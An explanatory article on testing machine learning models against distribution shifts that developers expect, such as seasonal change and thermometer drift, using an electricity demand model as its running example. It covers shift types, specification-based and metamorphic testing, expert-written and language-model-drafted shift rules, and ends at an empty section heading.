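# Testing machine learning models against distribution shifts that developers expect, such as seasonality and sensor drift

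## Distribution shift and testing from a specification

A machine learning model bases its predictions on patterns in its training data, and its developers usually test it on more data of the same kind. After deployment the data change, often in predictable ways. Shops sell more before Christmas, cameras collect dust, and instruments lose calibration. Developers who expect such a change can write it down as a rule, derive test cases from the rule, and run them before they release the model. This practice combines two older subjects, the statistics of *distribution shift*, which is a difference between a model's training data and the data it receives in use, and *specification-based testing*, a standard software engineering technique in which testers derive test cases from a statement of what the software must do.

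Suppose a utility's developers train a model on one winter of records to forecast a town's hourly electricity demand from the outdoor temperature. Each record pairs a reading from the town's thermometer with the demand in that hour. In these records, demand falls as the air warms because residents heat less. Summer will bring temperatures that the records do not contain, and demand will rise with the heat as residents switch on air conditioners. The thermometer's readings will also drift from the true temperature as it ages. The developers know before the release that both changes are coming. *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (Tamang, Bouadjenek and colleagues, 2025) mentions similar failures in models that forecast electricity demand from past usage times, temperature and humidity, which fail when the climate changes or renewable energy spreads.

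### Why a held-out score does not carry over

The usual check sets part of the data aside. ISTQB's *Certified Tester AI-Testing Syllabus* (2026), a course text of the International Software Testing Qualifications Board, describes three equivalent sets, for instance random selections from one dataset: one to train the model, one to tune it and one to test it. The utility's developers might keep back a random tenth of the winter hours and compute the average loss on them,

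R = (1/n) Σ L(f(xᵢ), yᵢ),

where f is the model, xᵢ the temperature reading in hour i, yᵢ the demand in that hour, n the number of hours and L a measure of error. As n grows, R approaches the expected loss under the distribution that produced those hours. It does so for that distribution alone. Tamang and colleagues state the condition formally: once the data in use are *out-of-distribution*, meaning that they come from a different distribution than the training data, the average over the sample no longer reflects the true expected loss. A thousand more winter hours would sharpen the estimate for winter and add nothing about July.

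Held-out data also fail to distinguish models that have learned different things. *Model Testing beyond Accuracy*, a set of lecture slides from Carnegie Mellon University, points out that many models can reach similar accuracy on data from the training distribution, whether they have learned the intended pattern or a shortcut. The utility could fit a straight line that slopes downward with temperature, or a curve that turns upward above 20 °C. The two would score about the same on winter hours but very differently on July hours.

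*When Benchmarks Lie* (2026), a study of classifiers that detect malicious prompts to language models, gives an idea of how large the gap can be. The study measured AUC, the probability that a classifier ranks a random malicious prompt above a random harmless one. A simple classifier built on the internal activations of Llama-3.1-8B, a language model from Meta, had an AUC of 0.997 on held-out test sets. When the researchers left an entire source dataset out of training and then tested on it, the AUC was 0.912, which means the share of misranked pairs rose from 0.3% to 8.8%. The two scores come from partly different pools of prompts, so the ratio between these error rates is approximate, but the held-out score was too optimistic for every model in the comparison.

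### What can shift

Write X for a model's inputs and Y for the outcomes it has to predict. The joint distribution P(X, Y) gives the probability of each combination of the two. Distribution shift means that

P_train(X, Y) ≠ P_use(X, Y).

The joint distribution factors in two ways, as P(Y|X)P(X) and as P(X|Y)P(Y), where P(Y|X) is the distribution of outcomes for a given input. *Challenges in Benchmarking Stream Learning Algorithms with Real-world Data* (2020) sets out a widely used classification, due to Moreno-Torres and colleagues in 2012, that asks which factor has changed:

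- **Covariate shift:** P(X) changes and P(Y|X) stays the same. The demographics of a firm's customers change over time, to take the example in *Characterizing Concept Drift* (2015), while customers of any given description behave as before.
- **Label shift**, or prior probability shift: P(Y) changes and P(X|Y) stays the same. During an outbreak more of a clinic's patients have influenza, though the illness produces the same symptoms.
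- **Concept drift**, or concept shift: P(Y|X) changes. *Managing dataset shift by adversarial validation for credit scoring* (2021) gives the case of a sudden change in the economy or in loan policy, after which the same application carries a different risk.

Label shift also changes P(Y|X), by Bayes' rule. Suppose that 80% of patients with influenza cough and 20% of the others do. If 10% of all patients have influenza, a coughing patient has it with probability 0.08 / (0.08 + 0.18), or about 31%. If an outbreak raises the share to 40%, the probability becomes 0.32 / (0.32 + 0.12), or about 73%. A model trained before the outbreak now underestimates this probability, even though the rates of coughing in the two groups have not changed. *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (2023) includes a table that marks P(Y|X) as changing under both label shift and concept shift, which differ in whether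 P(X|Y) stays the same. Terminology also varies between papers. *Learning under Concept Drift* (2020) applies "concept drift" to any change in the joint distribution over time, so a reader has to check which sense an author means.

Real changes rarely fit one type. For the utility, summer moves P(X) into a range that the winter records lack. If residents respond to a given temperature in the same way all year, this is only covariate shift. But an hour at 15 °C in May may need less power than an hour at 15 °C in November because the days are longer, so P(Y|X) may change too. An ageing thermometer that reads two degrees high changes both the distribution of readings and the demand that goes with each reading. This is a *measurement change*, a change in how the utility records the town, whereas the season is a *process change*, a change in the town itself.

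### How software engineers test from a specification

ISTQB's *CTFL Syllabus v4.0.1* (2024), the syllabus for its foundation course, defines specification-based or "black-box" techniques as those that derive tests from the software's specified behaviour and ignore its internal structure. "White-box" techniques derive tests from that structure, such as the paths through the code. As long as the required behaviour stays the same, black-box tests can still be used after the program is rewritten, and likewise after a utility retrains its model each year.

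An exercise in the Carnegie Mellon slides shows the method with a program that computes bus fares. Children under 2 ride free, children under 18 and passengers over 65 pay half, and everyone else pays $3. The full exercise also has a peak surcharge and free short trips. The tester first divides the inputs into *equivalence classes*, which are groups of values that the program should treat alike. Here the classes are ages 0 to 1, 2 to 17, 18 to 65, and 66 and over. If one value in a class exposes a defect, the others should too, so one test per class is enough. The tester could test ages 1, 10, 40 and 70, with expected fares of $0, $1.50, $3 and $1.50.

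*Boundary value analysis* then adds the ages at the edges of the classes (1 and 2, 17 and 18, 65 and 66), because programmers often set a limit one step too high or too low. Testing the two values at an edge can still miss a defect. In ISTQB's example, a programmer writes "x = 10" instead of "x ≤ 10". The values 10 and 11 both give the right result, and only 9 is likely to reveal the error. The international standard for test techniques, ISO/IEC/IEEE 29119-4, lists both methods as specification-based.

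Each test needs an *oracle*, a way to decide whether the output is correct. For bus fares, the oracle is the tariff and some arithmetic. For other programs, an oracle is hard to find. The Carnegie Mellon slides call this the oracle problem and give the example of a random medical image, which is easy to generate but hard to diagnose correctly. Testers can sometimes avoid the problem by using a *metamorphic relation*, a required relation between the outputs for two or more related inputs. For example, a credit rating should stay the same when the tester changes only the applicant's gender, and the tester can check this without knowing the right rating. The utility's natural oracle is the demand that the town's meters recorded, which is available only for past hours.

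### What changes for a learned model

If a program calculates a fare incorrectly, someone must fix the defect, but forecasting models routinely make errors. According to ISTQB's AI syllabus, any probabilistic model will make some errors, so correctness is assessed against a threshold for incorrect results, as in the quality standard ISO/IEC 25059. The syllabus's sample criteria include 95% accuracy for an image recogniser and 90% recall for a program that predicts defects, meaning it must find nine in ten of the actual defects.

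A requirement on a model under shift can therefore take two forms. It can limit the failure rate, for example by requiring that the summer forecast miss true demand by more than 10% in at most 5% of hours. Or it can limit the loss of accuracy, for example by requiring that the average error in summer exceed the average error in winter by at most two percentage points. These numbers are illustrative; a real utility would derive them from the cost of a bad forecast. The limit on lost accuracy isolates the effect of the shift, but a model that was poor to begin with can satisfy it. The limit on the failure rate rules out such a model but does not show whether the shift caused the failures.

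Equivalence classes also reduce testing less for a model than for a conventional program. One case per class was enough for the fare program because it treats every case in a class the same way. A model's errors are scattered within a class, so the tester needs a sample of cases from each. If a share p of n independent cases fails, the 95% margin of error is roughly 1.96 √(p(1 − p)/n). At an observed failure rate of 5%, that is about ±4.3 percentage points for 100 cases and ±1.4 for 1,000. Hours in the same heatwave are not independent, so 100 of them give a less precise estimate than the formula implies. ISTQB suggests that a requirement state the margin of error and confidence level along with the metric, so that the minimum number of tests can be determined.

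A deeper difference is that nobody has a full specification. According to ISTQB, the requirements for many AI-based systems begin as vague goals, and the training data then supply the detail implicitly. The utility needs a model because it cannot write down the correct demand for every hour. It can, however, write a partial specification, which states one condition and the performance the model must maintain under it. The Carnegie Mellon slides use the same term for the "capabilities" that testers check with CheckList, a 2020 method for language models.

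### Which shifts a developer can write down

How much a developer can specify depends on what they know about the change. For example, summer comes every year, and past weather records show roughly what temperatures to expect, so the developer can use those temperatures directly in a test.

Thermometer drift is harder to test for. The developers know that the thermometer will drift, and perhaps in which direction, but it may be off by half a degree or by three when a technician next services it. They can only test a range of amounts and record where the model stops meeting its bound. A requirement can still be precise and testable without a prediction of how far a sensor will degrade. For example, one of ISTQB's sample criteria requires a farm control system to notify the farmer when a sensor's visual performance degrades by more than 30%, and to deactivate itself if the loss passes 50% and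 the farmer has not responded.

Developers cannot write a rule for a change they do not foresee, such as the closure of a large employer or a new tariff that leads residents to run their appliances at night. In *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems*, a review of 136 studies, Naveed, Barnett and colleagues (2025) conclude that observation in production is necessary because testing before deployment cannot cover every scenario. The changes that developers can foresee vary over time. The spread of renewable energy may have surprised the developers of older demand models, but a developer who starts today can include it among the expected changes.

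### Monitoring and adversarial testing

*Monitoring* means observing a system in production to detect unwanted behaviour. Naveed and colleagues call it an extension of testing to runtime, and the two differ in who picks the conditions. Before deployment, developers choose the shift, know the right answers and can still hold back the release. A monitor registers whatever shift occurs, foreseen or not, but users are by then relying on the predictions. (ISTQB's term "drift testing" refers to checks on operational systems, so in spite of its name it belongs with monitoring.)

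Engineers often have to monitor a model without knowing whether its predictions were right. Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues (2026) note in *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* that a bank may learn of a loan default only months after it lent the money. Engineers therefore watch the inputs for changes, although these correlate only weakly with losses in performance. The utility, by contrast, can check each forecast soon after making it, because its meters supply the true demand.

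An alarm about the inputs does not identify the cause either. Leest and colleagues give the example of a music streaming service that predicts which subscribers will leave. If recorded activity drops, users may be listening less, or a fault in the data pipeline may have filled their activity counts with zeros. The researchers simulated both cases and estimated the model's F1-score, which combines precision and recall, using a method that assumes the users have changed. The estimate's average error was 0.01 when the users had changed and 0.16 when the pipeline had failed. In the pipeline case, assuming that performance had not changed would have given an error of only 0.09. These are simulations on one dataset, but the difficulty is general. A test before deployment avoids it because the tester introduced the change and so knows the cause.

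*ODP-Bench* (2025) compared ten algorithms that predict a model's performance on out-of-distribution data, using 29 datasets and 1,444 trained models. The algorithms worked on some kinds of shift, such as synthetic corruptions, but were unreliable across complex real-world shifts.

*Adversarial testing* assumes an attacker who looks for inputs on which the model fails, and looks again after the developers have repaired it. A thermometer's errors depend on its materials and upkeep, and they are not concentrated in the hours when the forecast is weakest. A test for expected drift therefore measures how well the model performs over the plausible range of errors, while an adversarial test looks for any failure the attacker could cause. A model that stays accurate under two degrees of drift may still give a wrong forecast when an attacker forges a series of readings, even if each reading is plausible.

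## What a rule about an expected shift must state, and where it comes from

"The thermometer may drift" is a sensible warning, but nobody can run it as a test. A tester also needs to know which records to alter, how to alter them and by how much, what the model should then do, and how much accuracy it may lose before the developers hold back the release. A complete shift rule therefore has five parts. For the utility's thermometer they could look like this, with illustrative numbers:

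| Part | Thermometer rule |
|---|---|
| Conditions | The thermometer has run for up to twelve months since its last service. Test cases come from winter hours in the month after a service, when its readings were still accurate. |
| Operation | Add δ degrees to every reading: x′ = x + δ. |
| Severity range | δ runs from 0 to 3 °C in steps of 0.5 °C. |
| Required behaviour | The forecasts should still match the metered demand, which a faulty thermometer does not change. |
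| Tolerated loss | The mean absolute error may rise by at most 25% over its value on the original readings. |

If a rule doesn't state its conditions, a tester might add three degrees to readings that were already two degrees too high, and end up testing an error of five degrees. If it doesn't state the operation, "drift" could mean a constant offset or a stretched scale. A stretched scale hardly changes readings near 0 °C, so tests of the two would give different results on the same cold week.

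The severity range matters because most models pass at some amounts of drift and fail at others. Suppose every forecast from a model falls by 2 MW for each degree Celsius the thermometer reads too high. The model's mean absolute error is 4 MW on accurate readings, and the rule allows up to 5 MW. If the model's original errors follow a normal distribution around zero, the mean absolute error grows to about 4.7 MW at 1.5 °C of drift, 5.2 MW at 2 °C and 6.6 MW at 3 °C. Whether the model passes a test at a single amount of drift therefore depends on whether the tester chooses, for example, 1 °C or 3 °C.

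Without the required behaviour, the tester has no oracle, meaning no way to decide whether a prediction is correct. A reading three degrees higher can come from a warmer hour, when demand really is lower, or from a faulty thermometer, when demand is unchanged, and the correct prediction depends on which it is. Without a tolerated loss, the tester cannot say whether a loss of 4.7 MW is a pass. Zero would be a poor default because it would reject almost any model that uses the temperature and pass one that ignores it.

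### Relations between outputs

The thermometer rule relies on metered demand. Where the correct outputs are unknown, a metamorphic relation can serve as the required behaviour. Zheng, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Bidirectional Empowerment of Metamorphic Testing and Large Language Models*, define it for a function f from inputs X to outputs Y as a relation

R ⊂ Xⁿ × Yⁿ, with n ≥ 2,

which n inputs and their n outputs must satisfy together if the program is correct. The tester chooses one or more *source inputs*, builds *follow-up inputs* from them by a fixed transformation, runs the program on all of them and checks R. In the earlier credit-rating example, the source input is an applicant's record, the follow-up input is the same record with a different gender, and R requires equal ratings.

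For the thermometer, the relation could be |f(x + δ) − f(x)| ≤ 5 MW. The utility could check it without any meter data, but would learn only how far the forecast moves. A forecast that starts out wrong and stays equally wrong satisfies the relation.

*Specifying and Testing k-Safety Properties for Machine-Learning Models* (Christakis, Eniser and colleagues, 2023) borrows a broader notion from formal verification. A *k-safety property* is a requirement that a tester can only check by comparing k runs of the program. Checking that a person with no income is denied a loan takes one run. Checking that a rejected applicant would still be rejected if their income fell takes two, so that requirement is a 2-safety property. Many common robustness and fairness requirements also have this form, such as the requirement that a small change to an image's pixels should not change its classification.

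### NOMOS, a language for such properties

The researchers designed a small language, NOMOS, in which developers write these properties. Adapted from the paper's examples, the loan property would look like this:

```
input x1;
var v1 := getFeat(x1, 1);
var v2 := v1 - randInt(1, 500);
var x2 := setFeat(x1, 1, v2);
requires 0 <= v2;
output d1;
output d2;
{
  d1 = predict(x1)
  d2 = predict(x2)
}
# 0 = denied, 1 = granted
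ensures d1 == 0 ==> d2 == 0;
```

The first lines take an applicant x1, read the income (feature 1), subtract a random amount and create a second applicant x2 who differs only in income. The `requires` line is the *precondition*, which excludes negative incomes. The block in braces is ordinary Python that calls the model. The `ensures` line is the *postcondition* that if the model denies the first applicant, it must also deny the second.

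The precondition contains the shift rule's conditions, the `var` lines contain its operation and the postcondition contains the required behaviour. The severity range is less visible because it is inside `randInt(1, 500)`. There is no separate place for a tolerated loss, because every violation counts as a bug, but a developer can work around this in the Python block. For a game in which a program lands a spacecraft on the moon, the researchers' test takes 20 runs, ten from an original starting position and ten from an easier one, using the same random seeds. It requires only that the program win at least as often from the easier position.

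A translator turns the specification into a Python test program, which would be 5.2 to 6.3 times as long if a developer wrote it by hand. The program draws a random input, usually from the model's test set, and applies the transformation. If the result breaks the precondition, the program discards the case and draws again. Otherwise it runs the model and checks the postcondition. It repeats this until it reaches a fixed number of tests, and it counts violations with identical inputs only once.

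Christakis and colleagues wrote 32 properties for models trained on seven datasets, and ran 5,000 tests per property with each of ten random seeds.

| Data | Example of a property | Properties violated |
|---|---|---|
| Reoffending risk (COMPAS) | More felonies should not lower the predicted risk | Neural network 7 of 12, decision tree 6 of 12 |
| Credit risk | A worse credit history should not make credit more likely | Neural network 6 of 10, decision tree 6 of 10 |
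| Handwritten digits | If the model reads a blurred digit correctly, it should read the sharp one correctly | 1 of 1 |
| Spoken commands | The same, with white noise instead of blur | 1 of 1 |
| Hotel reviews | More negative comments should not make the rating more positive | 4 of 4 |
| Moon landing game | If the lander succeeds, it should also succeed when the ground is lower | 2 of 2 |
| Walking robot | If the robot reaches the end, it should also do so on smoother ground | 2 of 2 |

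Of the 32 properties, 26 were violated by at least one model. The average number of distinct violations per 5,000 tests varied widely among these 26. The neural network for reoffending risk averaged only 0.5 violations of the property that more prior offences should not lower the predicted risk. The average was more than 3,300 for a second property of the moon landing game. Under this property, a lander that fails should also fail when the ground is higher. A count that high can mean that the model is poor, or that the property is poor because some failing landers might do better with a shorter descent.

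Models can also satisfy a property trivially. They did so for four of the six properties that no model violated, because those four concerned features that almost never affected the prediction. The digit property has a similar weakness as a shift rule. It applies only when the model reads the blurred image correctly, so a model that misreads every blurred image satisfies it. A rule for a camera that loses focus should instead require that if the model reads the sharp image correctly, it also reads the blurred one correctly, up to a stated amount of blur and in all but a stated share of cases.

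The researchers then used the violations for training. In the moon landing game, they started some training rounds from positions that had exposed a violation, and raised the share of such rounds as training went on. They trained ten models this way and ten in the normal way, saving and testing versions of each repeatedly during training. When they compared the version with the fewest violations from each run, guided training averaged 10.9 violations and normal training 16.7. Guided training had fewer violations in eight of the ten pairs and the same number in the other two. When they instead compared the versions with the highest game scores, guided training scored higher in nine of the ten pairs. This improvement is for one game, and the researchers used the same two properties to guide training and to count violations. They call it a feasibility study.

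### Capabilities and failure rates

NOMOS counts a single violation as a bug. Yang, Brower-Sinning and colleagues, in *Capabilities for Better ML Engineering* (2023), argue for a softer standard. They divide the behaviour people expect from a model into fine-grained specifications called *capabilities*, such as recognising pedestrians in wheelchairs or coping with extreme weather. They then measure the model's failure rate on each capability and look for those on which it does systematically worse. The tolerated loss fits naturally into a specification of this kind. However, a capability is usually just a phrase, such as "robust to extreme weather", which doesn't specify an operation or its severity.

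Developers supply these when they turn the capability into test data, which Yang and colleagues call instantiation. There are four common ways:

- Slicing selects existing cases that fit the description. The utility could pick the mildest hours of its winter records as a first hint of how the model handles warm weather. The correct answers come with the data, but the slice cannot contain conditions that never occurred.
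- Transformation alters existing cases, as the thermometer rule does, or turns sunny photographs into rainy ones. It can reach conditions outside the records, provided that the alteration is realistic and the correct answer is still known.
- Templates generate cases from a pattern with gaps. For a model that rates restaurant reviews, "The [dish] was not [adjective]" gives many negated sentences with little effort, though they all resemble each other.
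- New collection gathers fresh cases for the purpose. The utility could install a calibrated thermometer beside the ageing one and record both for a year. This gives the most direct evidence about real drift, but the developers must wait and pay for it.

A slice can be so broad that it tests very little. In an experiment on models that rate product reviews, Yang and colleagues instantiated "negation" by selecting all reviews that contain "not" or "n't". This matched 51.6% of the validation data, so the slice closely resembled the full set. A search for "would have", "could have" and "should have" matched 3.6% and gave a much more distinctive test. (The experiment's main question was whether such scores predict accuracy on other kinds of reviews.)

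### Operational design domains

Engineers of automated vehicles also write down expected conditions, but they do so to limit where the system may operate. *Operational design domain (ODD)* (2023), an entry in the British Standards Institution's vocabulary, adopts the definition of SAE International, an association of automotive engineers. An *operational design domain* is the set of operating conditions for which engineers have specifically designed a driving automation system or feature. It can include limits on environment, geography and time of day, and on whether certain traffic or road features are present. ASAM, a standards association for vehicle development, gives the example of a system whose domain is a four-lane divided motorway in dry conditions only. The international standard *Road Vehicles* prescribes a hierarchical taxonomy for writing such domains, mainly for vehicles at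 levels 3 and 4 of automation. At level 5 the domain is unlimited.

A design domain helps define the conditions, which are the first part of a shift rule, and can also limit the severity range. If the domain allows light rain but no snow, testers need rules for light rain. But a design domain doesn't specify how to produce test data or how much loss to tolerate, so it cannot replace the rules.

If a model fails a rule about a condition, developers can instead exclude that condition from the model's use. Under University of York guidance on autonomous vehicles, developers should show that the vehicle operates safely within the defined conditions, detects when they no longer hold, and then reaches a safe state, for instance by handing control back to a driver. If they cannot demonstrate enough safety within those conditions, they may have to restrict them further. The utility could similarly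 limit its model to readings below 20 °C and use another method in summer. Excluding a drifted thermometer is harder because a single reading does not reveal the drift. The utility would have to limit something it can observe, such as the number of months since the thermometer was last serviced.

### Getting the content from staff and records

Developers who have a format for a rule must still work out what to put in it. According to Yang and colleagues, developers find capabilities by drawing on domain knowledge, analyzing a model's errors and mining existing texts. Most of these strategies take considerable effort from experts or crowd workers, and developers often apply them unsystematically.

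*Expert-Driven Monitoring of Operational ML Models* (Leest, Raibulet and colleagues, 2024) proposes a more systematic procedure called *Expert Monitoring*. The procedure is designed for models already in use, but its first step also suits a developer who writes rules before release. Engineers use interviews and focus groups to ask staff in departments such as marketing, product development and data engineering which events could make the model unreliable. Where the correct outcomes are on record, the engineers also look for changes in the inputs that coincided with past drops in performance.

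They store each scenario in a fixed format. It names the model and describes the event, its likely severity, speed, duration and recurrence, and optionally a response, such as a particular fix. It also includes a Bayesian model of the affected inputs, in which the expert estimates a parameter θ of their distribution as

θ = Dist(location, spread).

The distribution's location is the expert's best guess, and its spread reflects how unsure they are. If a web shop plans a campaign for young people, an expert who is confident the average customer age will be 18 could enter a normal distribution with location 18 and spread 1. A less certain expert could give equal probability to every value from 16 to 20. Experts can also state the change relative to the training data, or for only one group of customers.

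The utility can use this to justify its severity range. If the technicians expect the thermometer to read 1.8 °C high after a year, with a standard deviation of 0.6 °C, then 95% of their normal distribution lies between about 0.6 and 3.0 °C. Testing up to 3 °C therefore covers nearly everything they consider plausible. The Expert Monitoring format has no field for the model's required accuracy, so the utility must still set the tolerated loss another way, for example from what a bad forecast costs it.

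Once the model is in use, the stored scenarios help engineers to explain a change in its inputs. For each scenario M and recent data D, the software calculates

P(M|D) ∝ P(M) P(D|M),

where P(M) is the expert's view of how likely the event is and P(D|M) is the probability of the data under the scenario, averaged over the expert's uncertainty about θ. It then compares the scenarios with a reference model built from the training data and shows the engineer which ones explain the new inputs better.

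Leest and colleagues tested this identification step on simulated scenarios. It was most accurate when the expert's estimates were close to the true values and the stated spread was small. Estimates that were further off could still lead to the right scenario if the expert had stated a wider spread to show they were unsure. These results support the calculation, but they don't show whether real staff can write scenarios with estimates of this quality, or whether engineers find the method useful. Leest and colleagues planned workshops, surveys and interviews to find out.

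### Rules drafted by language models

Interviews take time, and since 2024 several groups have tried using language models to propose rules instead. *Context-Aware Testing*, an approach from a 2024 paper of the same name, uses a language model to suggest where a model for tabular data is likely to fail. Column names are important here, because a language model might suggest a faulty thermometer if a column is called "outdoor_temp" but would not if it were called "x7".

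The number of valid drafts depends on the task. Zhang, Towey and colleagues (2025), in *Integrating Artificial Intelligence with Human Expertise*, gave GPT-4 the main inputs and outputs of nine programs and asked for eight metamorphic relations for each. Human experts scored the drafts for correctness from 0 to 3. On the six programs without AI components, average scores ranged from 1.6 for a weather forecasting system to 2.7 for a program that finds the shortest path through a network. A second copy of GPT-4, set up to evaluate the drafts by the same criteria, gave all six programs full marks, so a developer using it as a filter would have kept every draft.

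A relation with low marks was not always false, because the experts also deducted points for merely restating what the program does. The drafts for the weather system are instead too vague to test. One requires that scaling the input data lead to "predictable output changes", and another that forecasts get "predictably" worse when some data are missing. Neither draft specifies how much the output should change or how much worse a forecast may get, so a tester could not decide whether a forecast had passed.

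Liang, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *AutoMT*, gave three language models 110 traffic rules from Germany and California and had them rewrite the rules in a fixed pattern with a limited vocabulary: *given* a type of road, *when* the tester makes a specified change to the scene, *then* the vehicle should behave in a specified way. For example, given an intersection, when the tester adds a red light, then the vehicle should slow down. GPT-4o then chose the best draft for each rule. Three experts judged whether the results matched the traffic rules, and they agreed or strongly agreed in 93.3% of ratings for Germany and 94.4% for California.

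Two of the draft relations that experts rejected lacked a condition on the vehicle's speed. In one, a vehicle should slow down when the tester adds a 50 km/h sign, which is wrong if it is already driving at 40 km/h. In the other, a vehicle should keep its current speed at a green light, which is wrong if it is standing still. The researchers therefore matched each relation only to recordings in which the vehicle's speed fit the relation.

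Valid relations could still produce invalid tests. Only 40.7% of the test cases that AutoMT generated from German recordings, and 47.9% of those from California, passed the study's automated checks. Test cases based on relations written by human experts did about as well, at 50.4% and 38.8%. In both cases, tests failed mainly because the image editing software often did not make the requested change visible. When GPT-4o had the traffic rules but not the fixed vocabulary, the pass rates fell to 31.5% and 19.6%, partly because its instructions were too detailed for the image editor to carry out.

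Liang and colleagues also showed 118 of the valid cases to 15 licensed drivers and asked if the vehicle's behaviour was reasonable. The drivers' judgements matched the relations in 66.2% of cases, and the drivers found about a third of the violations flagged by AutoMT acceptable. In one of these, the tester had added snow and the vehicle kept its speed. The relation required it to slow down, but the drivers thought the conditions were safe enough. More accurate drafting would not settle a case like this, because people disagree about what the vehicle should do.

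## Whether the correct answer changes when the input does

A town's electricity demand is known once the meters have recorded it, but before a utility's developers can test a change in the temperature readings, they must decide whether demand changes too. Suppose that demand in the colder months is 100 − 2t megawatts at a true temperature of t °C, and that the average reading rises from 5 to 8 °C. If the weather has warmed because spring has arrived, average demand falls from 90 to 84 MW, and the forecast should fall too. If the thermometer has drifted and reads three degrees too high, average demand is still 90 MW and the forecast should not change. A model that receives only the readings will forecast 84 MW in both cases.

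A sensor error that adds three degrees to every winter reading produces the same distribution of readings as real warming of three degrees in every hour. Nobody can tell the cause from the readings alone, so a shift rule has to specify whether the sensor or the actual temperature changed.

Leest and colleagues, in their 2026 paper on the music streaming service, express the difference by borrowing a distinction from statistics between a true value and its measurement. Let X be the true inputs, Y the outcome and X* the inputs as recorded. The data then arise in two steps:

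1. The process P(X, Y) = P(X) P(Y|X) produces the true temperature and the demand.
2. The measurement P(X*|X) turns the true temperature into a reading.

A test for the arrival of spring needs the demand that goes with the new temperatures, because the season changes the process being measured. Sensor drift changes only the measurement, so a test for drift alone alters the reading and keeps the recorded demand. In a data pipeline, the measurement step may not involve a sensor. The researchers call this step "materialization", and it includes every table join and calculation between an event and the number that reaches the model.

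### Why a measurement change looks like concept drift

Concept drift is a change in P(Y|X), but engineers never see X. They can only compare outcomes with recorded inputs. If the measurement depends on the outcome only through the true input, the relationship they observe is

P(Y|X*) = Σₓ P(Y|X = x) P(X = x|X*).

The first factor describes how residents respond to the weather, and the second describes how a reading relates to the true temperature, which changes when the thermometer drifts. Before the drift, a reading of 8 °C meant a true temperature of 8 °C and a demand of 84 MW. After three degrees of drift, the same reading means 5 °C and 90 MW. The relationship between recorded temperature and demand has changed from 100 − 2x* to 106 − 2x*, although the residents behave as before.

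*Domain Adaptation under Missingness Shift* (Zhou, Balakrishnan and Lipton, 2022) describes a regional healthcare provider whose records marked 40.5% of 121,329 adults as vaccinated against COVID-19, while public data put the share in the region between 75.7% and 90.3%. Many people had been vaccinated at a pharmacy or a stadium, and the provider had no record of it. If the provider added a question about vaccination to its intake form, the recorded share would jump without any change in the patients' health. The meaning of "not marked as vaccinated" would also change, and a model that used it could make errors. Zhou and colleagues prove that the problem becomes ordinary covariate shift if the records flag which values are missing, provided that the gaps occur at random or depend only on fully recorded inputs.

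The cause also determines the remedy. Oda (2026), in *What Changed?*, proposes a monitor that distinguishes changes in P(Y|X) from changes in P(X) alone, and recommends retraining when P(Y|X) changes. The monitor has no category for measurement faults, so it would probably treat the drifted thermometer as a reason to retrain. The retrained model would work until a technician recalibrated the thermometer, and then its forecasts would be 6 MW too high. Decker, Thon and colleagues (2024), in *Explanatory Model Monitoring to Understand the Effects of Feature Shifts on Performance*, regard retraining as ineffective against a defective sensor. According to *Source-Free Adaptation to Measurement Shift via Bottom-Up Feature Restoration* (2021), recovering the original features is enough to restore performance under many real shifts.

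### Two ways to reproduce a shift

When outcomes arrive late, engineers can estimate the model's current performance by adjusting older reference data, which include outcomes, to resemble the new inputs. The two standard methods adjust the data differently and assume different causes of the shift.

*Importance weighting* leaves the reference records as they are and counts some of them more heavily. A record with input x receives the weight

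w(x) = p_new(x) / p_ref(x),

so inputs that have become twice as common count double. The method assumes that the same recorded input still goes with the same outcomes, which makes it suitable for a process change in P(X). Like slicing, it cannot create conditions that the reference data lack, and it struggles when there are many inputs. *Mandoline* (2021) therefore asks users to write simple yes-or-no functions for the ways in which they expect the data to shift, and computes the weights from those. Its estimates were up to three times as accurate as those of standard methods.

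*Optimal transport* alters the inputs and keeps the outcomes. It pairs reference records with new records so that the total distance between paired inputs is as small as possible:

minimise Σᵢⱼ c(xᵢ, x′ⱼ) πᵢⱼ,

where c is the cost of moving one input to the other, often the squared distance, and πᵢⱼ is the share of records that the method moves from xᵢ to x′ⱼ. The shares must add up to the two observed distributions. For the thermometer, the method pairs the coldest old reading with the coldest new one and so on up the scale, and thereby recovers the three-degree offset. Courty, Flamary and colleagues (2015), in *Optimal Transport for Domain Adaptation*, assume that a transformation T has changed the inputs while preserving the outcomes, P_ref(y|x) = P_new(y|T(x)), and list sensor drift among its possible causes. Decker and colleagues relax this assumption. If the two sides differ by at most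 ε in total variation, the largest difference in probability that they give to any event, then the estimated loss is within 2ε of the true loss, for losses between 0 and 1.

An invented example shows how much the choice matters. Suppose 10% of a streaming service's users are inactive, and 40% of inactive users and 5% of active users cancel. A model predicts that everyone with no recorded activity will cancel. One month, the share of users with no recorded activity rises to 55%. Either users have stopped listening, or a table join has failed for a random half of all users and the pipeline has filled in zeros.

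| Cause | Share who cancel | True F1 | Importance weighting | Optimal transport |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Users stopped listening | 24% | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.20 |
| The join failed | 8.5% | 0.20 | 0.56 | 0.20 |

Each method gives the same estimate in both rows because it has the same data in both. More data would not help. *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (2022) similarly argues that a method that consistently estimates the error under covariate shift will in general be wrong under label shift, and vice versa, because the same inputs are compatible with both.

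### The churn experiment

The errors given earlier for the streaming service came from importance weighting. Leest and colleagues also tried optimal transport on the same data. They simulated the change in behaviour by oversampling less active users, and the failed join by setting the activity features to zero in a random half of the rows. They also added a third scenario that combined the two changes. The table gives the mean absolute error of each estimate of the model's F1-score over 30 random draws.

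| Scenario | Assume no change | Importance weighting | Optimal transport |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour change | 0.12 | 0.01 | 0.41 |
| Failed join | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.05 |
| Both | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.36 |

Each method did better than assuming no change only when its assumption about the cause was right. When both changes occurred, keeping the old score would have worked better than using either method. Treating a real change in behaviour as a recording fault produced an error of 0.41, compared with 0.16 for the opposite mistake, though these figures come from one dataset and one model.

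Developers who write shift rules face the same choice. The thermometer rule in the previous section is a transport whose transformation the tester already knows, while selecting or reweighting the mildest winter hours is a crude form of importance weighting. If a developer uses a transport to test for spring, the test will penalise the model for correctly lowering its forecast.

### Reproducing both changes together

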